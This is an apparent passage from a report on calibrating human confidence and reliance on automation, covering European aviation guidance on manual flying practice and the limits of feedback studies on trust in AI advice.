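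European guidance is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, encourages manual practice in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but does not require it. Some European airlines tell pilots to use full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage them to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to choose the conditions for practice carefully and to monitor flight data for signs that manual flying is reducing precision.

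When pilots neglect to practise manual flying, it does not seem to be because they think it is unimportant. A 2024 safety paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes a survey of 5,650 pilots by IATA, an airline trade association that wanted to understand why many pilots were reluctant or unable to practise. The respondents considered good manual skills essential to safe flying.

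None of this guidance includes a test of whether practice makes pilots' confidence more accurate or improves their decisions about automation. Practising mostly in easy conditions also carries a risk, because a pilot who often lands by hand in clear weather has good evidence about their ability to do that, but much less about their ability to handle a failure in a storm. Recommendations behind the FAA guidance cite a NASA study which found that cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, fade quickly without practice. Simulator training can safely cover failures and storms, so it is a useful check on confidence gained from easier flights.

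### Limits of feedback

Few studies have tested whether the effects of feedback last. Participants in the income, alarm and blood cell experiments finished within about an hour, and the French students took their test two days after the workshop. The PRISM trial lasted a year, but it concerned confidence with computers, not decisions about when to rely on them.

Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. That is easy with old income records, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and some tasks have no single right answer. Organisations can use past cases with known outcomes, as Ma and colleagues did, but these may be easier or harder than the cases people face now, so people who learned to judge their ability accurately on the old cases could misjudge it on new ones.

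Correcting one belief can also unintentionally change another. In the second study by Colombatto and colleagues, seeing AI advice made people more confident in both themselves and the AI. Feedback on a joint decision can instead lower self-confidence, as it did for the chess players in Chong and colleagues' study who blamed themselves for the AI's bad suggestions.

Separate feedback on the person's answer and the AI's would make that mistake easier to avoid, but people would have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. That takes extra time, and many people use AI to avoid working out an answer themselves.
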